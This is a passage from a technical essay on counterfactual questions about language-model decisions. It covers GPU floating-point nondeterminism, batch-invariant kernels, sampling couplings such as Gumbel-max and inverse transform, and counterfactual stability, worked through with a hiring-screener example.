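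In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) argues that one coupling is the right one under certain conditions. Beckers agrees with Dawid that some of Pearl's background variables may be fictions, since a modeler can always turn chance into fixed response types by adding a variable that records each patient's type, whether or not such types exist. Beckers therefore allows only variables that stand for real properties and requires the model to be *causally complete*, meaning that it leaves out no causes of the outcome. In such a model, nothing real remains that could link the actual outcome to the one that would have occurred under another treatment, so Beckers concludes that the two are independent. Dawid had briefly suggested the same assumption in 2000 for models that include every relevant background factor.

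If a model containing only the drug and recovery were complete, the middle column of the table would be correct, and a patient who recovered with the drug would have had a 50% chance of recovering without it. For the screener at temperature 1, independence means the altered profile would have had a 55% chance of producing a "yes", the same as in a fresh run. Nobody can observe this independence or any other coupling. Beckers defends independence as a formal device that makes the unrealized outcomes irrelevant, so it settles the answer only for people who accept that reasoning.

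Models of patients are rarely complete, but Beckers notes that people can know all the causes in a system they built themselves, such as a computer program, including an AI system. Beckers prefers to ignore a program's pseudo-random generator as a detail of implementation. If an analyst includes the generator and its seed in the model, however, the system is deterministic, and Beckers fully accepts Pearl's method for realistic models of deterministic systems. The screener's 55% then becomes a definite "yes" or "no". When an applicant asks about the run that took place, the seed is as real a cause of the decision as any other, and leaving it out discards the information needed to answer the question.

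### Running both conditions

Dawid and Senn allow an exception to their claim that nobody can know both outcomes. People who completely understand a fully deterministic mechanism can predict its response to either treatment. Dawid and Senn consider such cases "very special and atypical". A network with a recorded seed is one of them. Nobody may be able to explain why it answers as it does, but the operator can find out both answers by running it.

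Dawid's argument assumes that a unit receives only one treatment, which is false for the screener. Here the unit is a computation, defined by the weights, the settings, the seed and everything in the input except the name. The operator can run it with the applicant's name and again with a different one, and the first run does not affect the second. Pearl had to assume that people stay the same between trials, but the operator can compare the files and rerun the original profile to see whether it gives the original answer. Differences in hardware or software sometimes change that answer.

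When both outcomes can be observed, their joint distribution can be found by counting. In the hiring audit, which ran at temperature zero, the name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's decision in 5.8% of pairs. If the auditors had submitted each profile under only one name, as a clinical trial gives each patient only one treatment, they could still have estimated the net gap of 2.12 percentage points. But they would have learned only that the name changes the decision in at least 2.12% of cases.

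Rerunning a network doesn't determine what the two runs ought to have in common. Dawid and Musio call that choice "a matter of imagination rather than science" and cite the US states that sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. The states compared their actual costs with those in a hypothetical world where the companies had revealed the dangers of smoking early on. In that world people might have lived longer and cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if people live equally long in both worlds but are healthier in the hypothetical one. Reusing the seed is also such a choice, but a network's operator can carry it out exactly.

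If the operator kept neither the seed nor the code that turned random numbers into words, the rejected applicant is in the same position as a patient. The probability that the altered profile would have changed the rejection is between 38% and 75%, and more runs will not narrow this range.

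## Rerunning the same decision

An operator who saved the weights, the profile and the seed may still get a different answer from a rerun, even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on details that few people would count as part of the case, such as how many other applicants the server was processing.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists what an operator must record to repeat a language model's arithmetic exactly on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models:

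- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format that the deployed system used
- how the operator divided the work among several GPUs
- the version of every piece of software, including the *kernels*, which are small programs that carry out single operations such as a matrix multiplication
- the *batch size*, meaning the number of requests that the GPU processed together, at every step

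This list covers only the arithmetic. If the program samples, the operator also needs the seed and the decoding settings, such as the temperature.

The input must also match exactly, including text the user never typed. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the instructions above the user's prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone made outputs differ between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts, which looked like a hardware effect.

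### Why the rounding varies

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps between two and three decimal digits, compared with about seven in the 32-bit format FP32.

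A network adds up thousands of products to compute a single activation, and a GPU can divide such a sum among its cores in many ways. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, put the differences down to the scheduling of parallel threads. Horace He quotes their explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) and argues that it misses the main cause. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time. What changes on a busy server is the batch size, which can alter the output as follows:

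1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, so the batch size depends on how busy it is.
2. The software picks a fast way to divide the sums for that batch size. With few requests, for example, it may split each sum among several cores that would otherwise sit idle.
3. A different split adds the numbers in a different order, so the rounding changes and the logits shift slightly.
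4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one has the higher score.
5. The program appends the winning token to the text, so every later step starts from a different input.

A kernel is *batch-invariant* if the batch size never affects the result for an individual request. Most standard kernels are not.

Cankaya's experiments largely support this account. With the listed conditions fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different physical cards of the same model. The number of other requests in a batch could change the result, but their content never did. The exception was a kernel used for some models whose weights are compressed to small integers. Its cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the result depends on thread scheduling, and even a complete record of the settings can't make the run repeatable.

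The amount of free GPU memory can also affect the answer. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has many feedforward blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some programs run these models on one computer by keeping some experts on the GPU and the rest on the CPU, which rounds differently. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IsoMoE*, started one such program, llama.cpp, while another process occupied 4 GiB of GPU memory. More experts ended up on the CPU, and only 3 of 16 answers to math problems stayed the same. Rounding can also change which of two nearly tied experts the router picks, which sends the token through a different part of the network.

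### How far the outputs diverge

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels instead, all 1,000 texts were identical.

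Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Results varied most for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering. On a 30-problem math competition, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32 both figures were zero. On a larger set of math problems, more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

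In one example, two words were nearly tied, and the more probable one changed between runs. The model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another, after identical text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

A screener that replies with a single word has only one token that can flip, so small errors can't build up through the text. If the screener reasons for several thousand tokens first, an early flip can lead it to follow a different argument before it answers "yes" or "no".

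### Comparing the margin with the noise

The *margin* of a decision is the gap between the two highest logits, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities at temperature 1. The *noise* is how much rounding shifts that gap when the hardware, software or batch size changes. At temperature zero, rounding can flip the decision only if the noise is larger than the margin and favors the second-ranked token.

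Cooper and colleagues measured both for three small models on three types of GPU. In BF16, switching GPUs shifted the gap by a median of 0.063. The hiring screener described earlier has logits of 2 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Its gap of 1 is about sixteen times the median shift, so its answer would almost certainly stay the same on a different GPU. If the probabilities were 50.5% and 49.5%, the gap would be only 0.02, and the answer could easily depend on the GPU.

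The same comparison explains why long outputs rarely repeat. About 1% of the tokens in these tests had a margin below 0.1, so roughly 0.6% had one below 0.063. Half of all shifts widen the margin, so the chance p that a given token flips is about 0.3%. Over L tokens, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, or about 95% for 1,000 tokens. Cooper and colleagues made a fuller version of this calculation for 18 combinations of model, test and method, and their predictions were typically about one and a half times the measured rates. They also found that reducing noise tenfold reduces flips only tenfold, so flips remain possible at any precision short of exact.

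A yes-or-no decision on a borderline applicant would probably change more often across reruns than the average token, because many tokens just finish a word and have no close alternative.

At higher temperatures, noise is most likely to change the decision when the random draw was close to the threshold. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeated prompts 50 times on each of four types of chip and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities near the middle of the range varied most and those near 0 or 1 barely varied, so a single run gives a fair idea of the risk. Only about 1% of the probabilities varied by as much as 5 percentage points. The screener outputs "yes" if its draw falls below 0.27. A draw of 0.35 is 8 points above that threshold, so noise would probably not change the "no", but it could if the draw were 0.28. This assumes that the rerun makes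 the same draws. Yuan and colleagues warn that a different order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers even when the seed is the same.

Noise can also mislead someone testing a counterfactual. Suppose the real profile gets a "no" by 0.02, and the same profile with another name gets a "yes" by 0.03. The name may have changed the decision, or the two runs may have used different batch sizes and so rounded differently. To tell which, the operator can rerun the original profile under the same conditions as the altered one, then repeat both under other conditions. If the name changes the decision every time, the answer doesn't depend on the rounding.

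If the results conflict, the answer depends on whether the batch and the hardware count as part of the case. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) raises this question and sides with users, who expect the same prompt to give the same output whatever else the server is doing. But when an applicant asks about the run that took place, the specification should hold the GPU and batch size fixed, because they are facts about that run. It should let them vary if the question is how the screener treats such profiles in general.

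Holding them fixed doesn't guarantee the same order of addition. A name that splits into more tokens makes the input longer, and the software may then divide the sums differently. This difference needn't count as an error in the rerun, since the server would have divided the sums the same way if it had received the altered profile originally.

### What exact repetition costs

Engineers can make the arithmetic independent of the conditions, or record the conditions and reproduce them. The first approach is usually slower. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally and 42 seconds with batch-invariant kernels and an improved attention kernel. Gu and colleagues cite figures showing that SGLang, a popular serving program, loses up to 52% of its throughput in deterministic mode. Newer systems do better. According to Cankaya, the developers of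 DeepSeek-V4 report minimal overhead from their batch-invariant kernels. Gu and colleagues' own system gives identical output wherever the experts are, and generates text 1.26 times as fast, on average, as the fastest alternative they tested.

Matching results across different GPUs is harder. Running everything in FP32 makes flips rare but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of every addition in the *linear layers*, the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. With ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and test, produced text that differed between at least two of their three GPU types. With the fixed order, every problem matched in eleven of twelve combinations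 of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem differed because of an attention kernel they had not modified. Their method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but it avoids the GPU's fastest circuits, whose rounding differs between generations of chips.

Different kernels can produce different outputs even on a single GPU. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, compared two supposedly interchangeable kernels for models that store their numbers as 8-bit integers with scaling factors. The two produced different text for all eight test prompts. When Chen rebuilt the models with power-of-two scaling factors, which multiply without rounding error, the text matched for all eight prompts at each of three model sizes. The models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly they predict text, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

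All these methods have to be in place before the decision. An operator who switches to FP32 afterwards gets an answer that is easy to repeat but may not be the one the applicant received. Rebuilding the model with new scaling factors changes its weights. For a decision already made on an ordinary server, the operator has to reproduce the original rounding. Cankaya showed that this can be done without the original hardware, by writing a program that imitates four types of GPU on an ordinary processor. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from an attention block. The imitation is slow, but the server loses almost no speed because it only has to log the batch size as it runs, one whole number per step.

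### What users of closed models can repeat

Someone who uses a commercial model only through the company's interface can resend the same prompt with the same settings, but can't choose the GPU, kernels or batch size, and may not see all the text the company adds to the prompt. Joshi and colleagues note that providers may also replace the model without changing its name. OpenAI has offered a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice changes, but promised only "mostly consistent" outputs.

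Such a user can still learn how often the service gives each answer. If all 100 repeats at temperature zero return "no", the service probably answers "yes" less than 3% of the time under the conditions of the test. If the interface reports token probabilities, the user can also compute the margin. Neither result is strong evidence about a decision made last spring if the company has since updated the model. The company could rerun that decision if it kept the weights and the log, so the question may well be testable, but the applicant can't run the test.

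### Agents need a recorded environment

An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or sending an email, and receives the results as new input. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe this process as a loop. The model produces text, the program turns the text into an action, and the environment returns an observation, which becomes part of the model's next input. The observation depends on the action and on the state of the environment at that moment. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't stop a webpage or a database row from changing.

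They recommend snapshots of the environment, recorded tool outputs and replay environments. Recorded outputs are enough to repeat the original run, because the operator can feed the agent the same observations in the same order. A counterfactual rerun needs more once the agent does something new. Suppose a recruiting agent originally emailed an applicant to ask about a gap in employment, but asks about a work permit when the name on the profile is changed. The recording contains no reply to the new question. The rerun is as good as one of the simple screener until the agent's actions differ from the original ones, and if they never differ, the recording is enough to finish it.

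When the agent takes a new action in a rerun, the operator needs an environment that can respond. A copy of a database, restored to its state on the day, can return results for a query that nobody made at the time, but a folder of saved webpages is enough only if it includes the page the agent requests. No one can restore the applicant to that day and send the other email. Another language model could play the applicant, but the rerun would then show what the agent would have decided after that model's reply, and rerunning the agent can't establish whether the applicant would have written the same thing.

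## What the model would have said with the same randomness

Suppose a screening model samples at temperature 1. Its operator can repeat every calculation exactly and has kept the random draw that led to a rejection. To determine what the model would have output for an altered profile, the operator also needs a rule for which token the same draw would have produced from the new probabilities. Such a rule is a coupling, and the sampling program contains one.

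### Two ways to draw a token

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the two standard methods of sampling a token. *Inverse-transform sampling* divides a line of length 1 into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The program draws a number U uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose piece contains U. The earlier rule for the screener, under which it answers "yes" if U is below the probability of "yes", is an example with "yes" at the start of the line. Rearranging the pieces doesn't change their lengths, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect how often each one comes up.

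*Gumbel-max sampling* draws a separate random number U for every token in the vocabulary. The program divides each token's logit by the temperature, adds the noise G = −log(−log U), and outputs the token with the highest total. Because this noise follows the *Gumbel distribution*, each token's chance of having the highest total equals its softmax probability. The method suits GPUs because they can handle every token separately, without sorting or running totals.

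An equivalent method with easier arithmetic uses waiting times. The quantity −log U behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1, so dividing it by a token's probability p gives that token an average wait of 1/p. The token with the shortest wait is always the one with the highest total.

### One output, several counterfactuals

In this example, the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the real prompt, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under an altered prompt. The program ran on the real prompt and output A.

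With inverse-transform sampling in the order A, B, C, the output A means U was below 0.5. Under the altered prompt, A's piece runs from 0 to 0.2, B's from 0.2 to 0.5 and C's from 0.5 to 1. Of the values of U below 0.5, two fifths fall in A's piece, three fifths in B's and none in C's.

In the order B, A, C, the output A means U was between 0.3 and 0.8. Under the altered prompt, A's piece runs from 0.3 to 0.5 and C's from 0.5 to 1. A again keeps two fifths of its original range, but the other three fifths go to C.

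Gumbel-max takes more work:

1. In the real run, A had the shortest wait. Call it t. The shortest wait follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so the average of e^(−kt) is 1/(1 + k) for any positive k.
2. The altered prompt multiplies each wait by the old probability divided by the new one. A's wait becomes 2.5t, B's stays the same, and C's shrinks to 0.4 of its old length.
3. B and C both had waits longer than t in the real run, so B's new wait is longer than t and C's is longer than 0.4t. Exponential waits have no memory, so beyond those points B's wait ends at a rate of 0.3 and C's at a rate of 0.5.
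4. Between 0.4t and t, only C's wait can end. The chance that it doesn't is e^(−0.3t), which averages 1/1.3, or 77%. C is the output in the other 23% of cases.
5. Between t and 2.5t, B's or C's wait can end. The chance that neither has ended by 2.5t is e^(−1.5t), which averages 1/2.5, or 40%. In those cases A is still the output.
6. That leaves 37%, which B and C divide in the ratio of their rates, 3 to 5. B gets 14% and C gets another 23%, for a total of 46%.

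Someone who ignores the original run and draws again gets the altered prompt's own probabilities, 20%, 30% and 50%.

Aboulalaâ notes that, in practice, programs using inverse-transform sampling list the tokens from most to least probable, because a common setting that discards improbable tokens has already sorted them. With this ordering, the tokens are listed A, B, C for the real prompt and C, B, A for the altered one. C's piece then runs from 0 to 0.5 for the altered prompt. Since U was below 0.5, the output would certainly have been C.

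| How the two runs are linked | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse transform, order A, B, C | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Inverse transform, order B, A, C | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Inverse transform, most probable token first | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 40% | 14% | 46% |
| Independent redraw | 20% | 30% | 50% |

All five rows fit the same two sets of probabilities, so nobody can tell them apart by counting outputs. Under any coupling, A's share is at most 40%, because the altered prompt produces A in 20% of runs, and even if all of those had also produced A originally, they would make up two fifths of the original A's. C's share can be anything from 0% to 100%.

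The hiring screener, whose probability of "yes" rises from 27% to 55%, shows the same spread. Inverse-transform sampling in a fixed order and Gumbel-max both give the 38% chance of a "yes" worked out earlier. If the program lists the more probable answer first, a "no" on the real profile means that U was below 0.73, and "yes" on the counterfactual profile covers 0 to 0.55. The chance is then 0.55 / 0.73, or 75%, the highest that the percentages alone allow.

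### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, looked for a principle that would exclude the odder couplings. They were studying computer-learned treatment policies for sepsis and wanted to find the simulated patients whose outcomes such a policy would have changed. In one of their examples, a patient has the second of four possible outcomes. A different treatment leaves that outcome's probability at 25% and lowers the third outcome's from 30% to 25%. Inverse-transform sampling in numerical order nevertheless implies that the patient would have had the third outcome under that treatment. Swapping the last two outcomes in the order changes the implied outcome to the fourth.

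*Counterfactual stability* excludes the switch to the third outcome. Let p be the original probabilities and p′ the altered ones. If y occurred, then another outcome y′ can't be the counterfactual outcome when

p′(y) / p(y) ≥ p′(y′) / p(y′).

The output can switch only to an alternative whose probability grew by a larger factor than the original output's did. For example, if a model output A when A had a 60% probability and B had 40%, a change that raises A to 70% leaves the output as A.

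Oberst and Sontag proved that Gumbel-max always satisfies this condition. They also proved that with only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, an older assumption that is enough to determine the counterfactual answer. For the screener, that answer is 38%. The sorted order that gives 75% violates the condition because it turns some "yes" answers into "no" even though "yes" has become more likely.

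With three tokens, stability determines less. In the example above, A's probability shrank by the largest factor, so a run that output B or C can't switch to A. Every A under the altered prompt must come from a run that originally gave A, so exactly 40% of those runs still give A. The other 60% can switch to B, to C, or to any mixture of the two. The two fixed orders in the table give the extremes, and both satisfy stability for this pair of prompts.

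*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) answered a question that Oberst and Sontag had left open by showing that Gumbel-max is one of many stable couplings. It also showed that stability can allow outcomes it seems designed to exclude. Suppose the outcomes "bad", "better" and "best" have probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% without treatment, and 20%, 20% and 60% with it. An untreated patient did "better", and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Stability still allows "bad" as this patient's counterfactual outcome with treatment, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" but not that of "bad". Gumbel-max gives that outcome a probability of about 6%.

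Haugh and Singal prefer to compute the highest and lowest answers that any causal mechanism allows, and to add stability only where knowledge of the case supports it. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also compute such ranges and name language-model counterfactuals as an application. They find that without further assumptions the ranges are often too wide to use, or even run from 0 to 1. So they combine stability with a second condition, that having seen an outcome can't make it less likely in the altered case or make the other possible outcomes more likely. In the three-token example, the two conditions put B between 10% and 30% and C between 30% and 50%. Gumbel-max's answers of 14% for B and 46% for C fall within these ranges, but so do many others.

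### Replaying recorded noise

Chatzi and colleagues built a Gumbel-max sampler for two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, so that a user could change a word in a model's output and see how the text would have continued. In their example, a model says its favorite color is blue, "the color of the sea". If a user changed "blue" to "purple", a replay with the same noise might continue with "the color of lavender", while fresh noise might lead to a different kind of sentence.

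The sampler stores the random number generator's state at every token so that it can restart from the middle of the text with the same randomness. If it instead restarted there with the original seed, the generator would begin its sequence again, and the next token would get the first token's noise. In PyTorch, a common software library, each state takes 16 whole numbers, which is far less than storing separate noise for every token in the vocabulary.

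In one test, Llama 3 wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who seeks a golden island, finds a chest of treasure and sails away with nothing. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence. With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed word for word the same until the island came into sight, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship, again with the original noise, changed only the final words. Since both of these runs reused the original noise, their different endings came from changes in the model's probabilities.

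They then replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 prompts and measured the edit distance between the new and original continuations. Replayed noise gave closer matches than fresh noise for both models. Inverse-transform sampling with the same U also beat fresh noise, but by less than Gumbel-max.

A replay with either sampler also depends on how the noise is matched to the new text. The method matches it by position, applying the noise from the twelfth token to the twelfth token of the new text. If the altered run inserts one extra token, every later token gets the noise originally used for the token after it, even if the sentences are otherwise the same. Matching the noise to sentences instead would give different counterfactuals.

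Chatzi and colleagues also used their sampler to look for bias. Llama 3 generated census records for 114 people, and the median income was the same for men and women. But when the researchers changed a person's sex in the record and reused the same noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The coupling affects how many people's incomes change, but not the mean change averaged over the random draws, because that mean is the difference between two averages.

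### Inferring the noise afterwards

Often nobody recorded the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues generate counterfactuals for existing text by inferring what the noise could have been, a method they call *hindsight Gumbel sampling*. In terms of waiting times, the method works as follows for each token of the text:

1. Draw a wait for the token that appeared, from an exponential distribution with an average of 1.
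2. Draw a wait for every other token in the vocabulary, with the condition that it must be longer.
3. Multiply each wait by its token's probability. This removes the model's contribution and leaves noise that would have produced the original text.
4. Run the altered model with this noise, and use fresh noise for any tokens beyond the original length.

Each pass gives one possible counterfactual, and repeated passes show their distribution. In the three-token example, the proportions would approach 40%, 14% and 46% over many passes.

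All of this assumes that Gumbel noise produced the original text. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the assumption with a theory of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In this theory, each option has a fixed value, random noise raises or lowers it, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If there are more than two options and the noise for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, only Gumbel noise produces softmax probabilities, so Gumbel-max is the only coupling of Thurstone's type. But a program can pick tokens in other ways, such as inverse-transform sampling. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their argument as an appeal to precedent and accept that other stable couplings exist.

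They used the method to test whether common ways of altering a model change only what they are meant to change. They used MEMIT, which edits a model's weights to change a single fact, to make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They also *steered* models, which means altering activations while a model runs, to make the models more truthful or to change the gender they associate with biographies. They also compared Llama 3 with a version that its developer had trained to follow instructions.

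The original models continued 500 sentence openings from Wikipedia that had little to do with any of these changes. A change without side effects would have left the continuations unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10–15% between the original and counterfactual texts. In a counterfactual from the instruction-trained Llama, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. On 75 sentences about the Louvre, the edited model put the museum in Rome in 54.6% of the counterfactuals and left it in Paris in the rest. It also changed other details, such as moving the Louvre's founding from 1308 to 1108 and making its founder a Pope Hadrian in one sentence.

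### How much disagreement the sampler adds

Some of these differences could come from the coupling instead of the edit. The *total variation distance* d between two sets of probabilities is the smallest amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. No coupling can make two outputs differ less often than d. With Gumbel-max, they differ at most 2d / (1 + d) of the time, which is less than twice the minimum. In the three-token example, d is 30%. Across all runs, including those that originally gave B or C, the outputs differ 37% of the time with Gumbel-max, 60% with the order A, B, C, and 30%, the minimum, with the order B, A, C.

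The coupling that Ravfogel and colleagues used is therefore not the main cause of the side effects they found, at least for any single token. The limit is looser over a whole sentence, because one early difference changes the context for every later word.

Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, measured how much the choice matters in practice. They train models on text that strangers' computers generate, and those computers may run a slightly different version of the model. A coordinator fixes the noise for every token in advance. The trainer can then compute which token its own version would have output with the same noise after the same preceding text. The following figures cover only positions where the most probable token had a probability below 99%:

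| Set-up | Smallest possible disagreement | Gumbel-max | Inverse transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer in BF16 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Output layer in FP32 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Weights in an 8-bit format | 3.2% | 3.9% | 8.1% |

Fanucci and El Hassani blame most of the extra disagreement under inverse-transform sampling on the numbering of the vocabulary. A token's piece starts where the pieces of all lower-numbered tokens end, so small differences in the probabilities of thousands of improbable tokens add up and shift the boundaries of the probable ones. With Gumbel-max, a change in one token's logit affects only that token's total. While the system still used inverse-transform sampling, the extra disagreement caused one of its automatic checks to reject 55 of 64 groups of honest answers to instruction-following tasks.

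These measurements compare versions of a model on the same text. Changing the name on a profile may change the probabilities much more, but the same limits apply. A fixed numbering of tokens can still add disagreement unrelated to the name.

### Simply running the new prompt

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Sander Beckers argues that none of this machinery is necessary. A user can find out what a model might have said to another prompt by giving it that prompt. Formally, the probability of a counterfactual output, given the original prompt and output, equals the ordinary probability of that output under the new prompt. Beckers calls this the *simple semantics*. It gives 20%, 30% and 50% for the three-token example and 55% for the screener.

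Everyone accepts this rule at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, the answer depends on whether the pseudo-random generator counts as part of the model. On the *literal* reading of the program it does, so the model is deterministic, Pearl's method applies, and the details of the sampler matter. On the *idealized* reading, each token is a truly random variable with the probabilities that the network computes, and the generator only imitates that randomness.

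Beckers proves that the simple semantics follows from the idealized reading. In this framework, the actual run shows only what each variable did given the actual values of its causes. Every token a language model outputs depends on the entire prompt, so changing the prompt changes the causes of every token, and the original output provides no information about the new tokens.

Beckers prefers the idealized reading partly because the literal one can make the answer depend on when the program runs. Suppose a program uses the time of execution as its seed, and someone ran it on a Tuesday. On the literal reading, "What would the output have been with a different prompt?" may have a different answer from "What would it have been with a different prompt on Wednesday?" The day is irrelevant to what the user wants to know, and Beckers concludes that a useful account should ignore it.

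On this view, the Gumbel approach is neither literal nor idealized, because it makes the sampler part of the causal model but also assumes that researchers can replace a model's sampler and still have the same model. Beckers also objects that it does more than enforce stability. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the second occurs, and a change makes them 40%, 0% and 60%. Stability allows the answer to match the new probabilities, 40% for the first outcome and 60% for the third. Gumbel-max gives 35% and 65%, and Beckers finds nothing in the actual observation to justify the shift. If the program draws Gumbel noise, the shift is correct, because many replayed runs would show it. If the program uses another method, Beckers is right that the shift comes only from the choice of model.

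The simple semantics works on closed models, and for short answers a user can estimate the probabilities by repeating the prompt. It also avoids a bias towards the original output that hinders a search for a small change that would produce a very different answer. For a yes-or-no screener, though, this bias doesn't affect which change to a rejected profile helps most, because the 38% and the 55% both rise with the probability of "yes".

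The simple semantics handles trivial changes to the prompt badly. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 uniformly at random and outputs 417. With the same prompt, the counterfactual output is 417 by definition. But if we add a space to the prompt and every probability stays exactly the same, the simple semantics gives 417 only a 1 in 1,000 chance, while stability gives it 100%. If the original noise had been recorded and replayed, Gumbel-max sampling or inverse-transform sampling with a fixed order would also produce 417.

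Beckers shows how to add stability to the simple semantics by removing the outputs that stability excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The result is no longer a coupling. In the three-token example, when the real prompt produces A, stability excludes nothing, so A keeps its 20% chance. When the real prompt produces B or C, stability excludes A. Averaged over the real prompt's outputs, the counterfactual answer is A in 10% of cases, although the altered prompt produces A in 20% of runs. Beckers presents such rules as deliberate biases for particular purposes, and the mismatch in frequencies is a drawback of using them.

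### When the operator kept the draw

Beckers considers the literal method impossible in practice because language models keep no record of their own sampling. The network doesn't, but the program that runs it can, as the sampler with stored generator states shows. If the operator logged the seed and the sampling code, and can reproduce the arithmetic, running the model on the altered profile gives one definite answer, as Beckers accepts.

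The example about Tuesday doesn't count against this answer. When we ask about the run that took place, we hold the day fixed, just as we hold the job posting fixed. If we also moved the run to Wednesday, we would be asking a different question. The example is a stronger objection when the user cares about the model's general behavior, because then no particular seed matters.

But a definite answer can depend on the order in which the program lists "yes" and "no", which seems irrelevant to the question. If "yes" comes first, a logged draw of 0.35 gives "no" for the applicant's real profile and "yes" for the altered one. If "no" comes first, its range is 0 to 0.73 for the real profile and 0 to 0.45 for the altered one, so the same draw gives "no" both times. For each profile, the network's probabilities are the same in both programs. Gumbel-max makes the chance of a switch independent of how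 the vocabulary is numbered, but the answer in a particular case can still depend on the numbering, because a different one might assign each token a different random number.

The order of the tokens is nevertheless a fact about the program that rejected the applicant, so "What would this program have output?" has a determinate answer, which a rerun can test. "Did the name affect how the model assessed me?" is a question about the probabilities, and the rise from 27% to 55% shows that it did, without any coupling. An operator who reports only the rerun may mislead an applicant whose draw was far from the boundary, because the output stays "no" even though the name roughly doubled the chance of a "yes".

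Without a log of the sampler, the operator has to choose a coupling after the decision. Fanucci and El Hassani's system prevents this. When the coordinator releases a version of the model, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to the secret number that generates the noise and reveals the number later. A company that screens applicants could do the same. The coupling would still be a convention, but the company would have fixed it before anyone knew whose case it would help.

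## Effects that combine two runs, and activation patching

Rerunning the screener on an altered profile shows whether the change affected the decision, but not which parts of the network carried the effect. To find out, a researcher can use activation patching, which gives one component the activation it had for another profile. The network is then in a state that combines two runs. Statisticians have argued about such states in people since the early 1990s, and many doubt that anybody can answer questions about them.

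### Direct and indirect effects

*Mediation analysis* estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, or *mediator*. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses the example of JOBS II, a study of unemployed people. The researchers invited 1,249 of them to workshops on looking for work and gave another 552 a booklet of tips. They expected the workshops to reduce depression, partly by helping people find jobs. Employment is the mediator here, and the analysis estimates how much of the reduction came from it.

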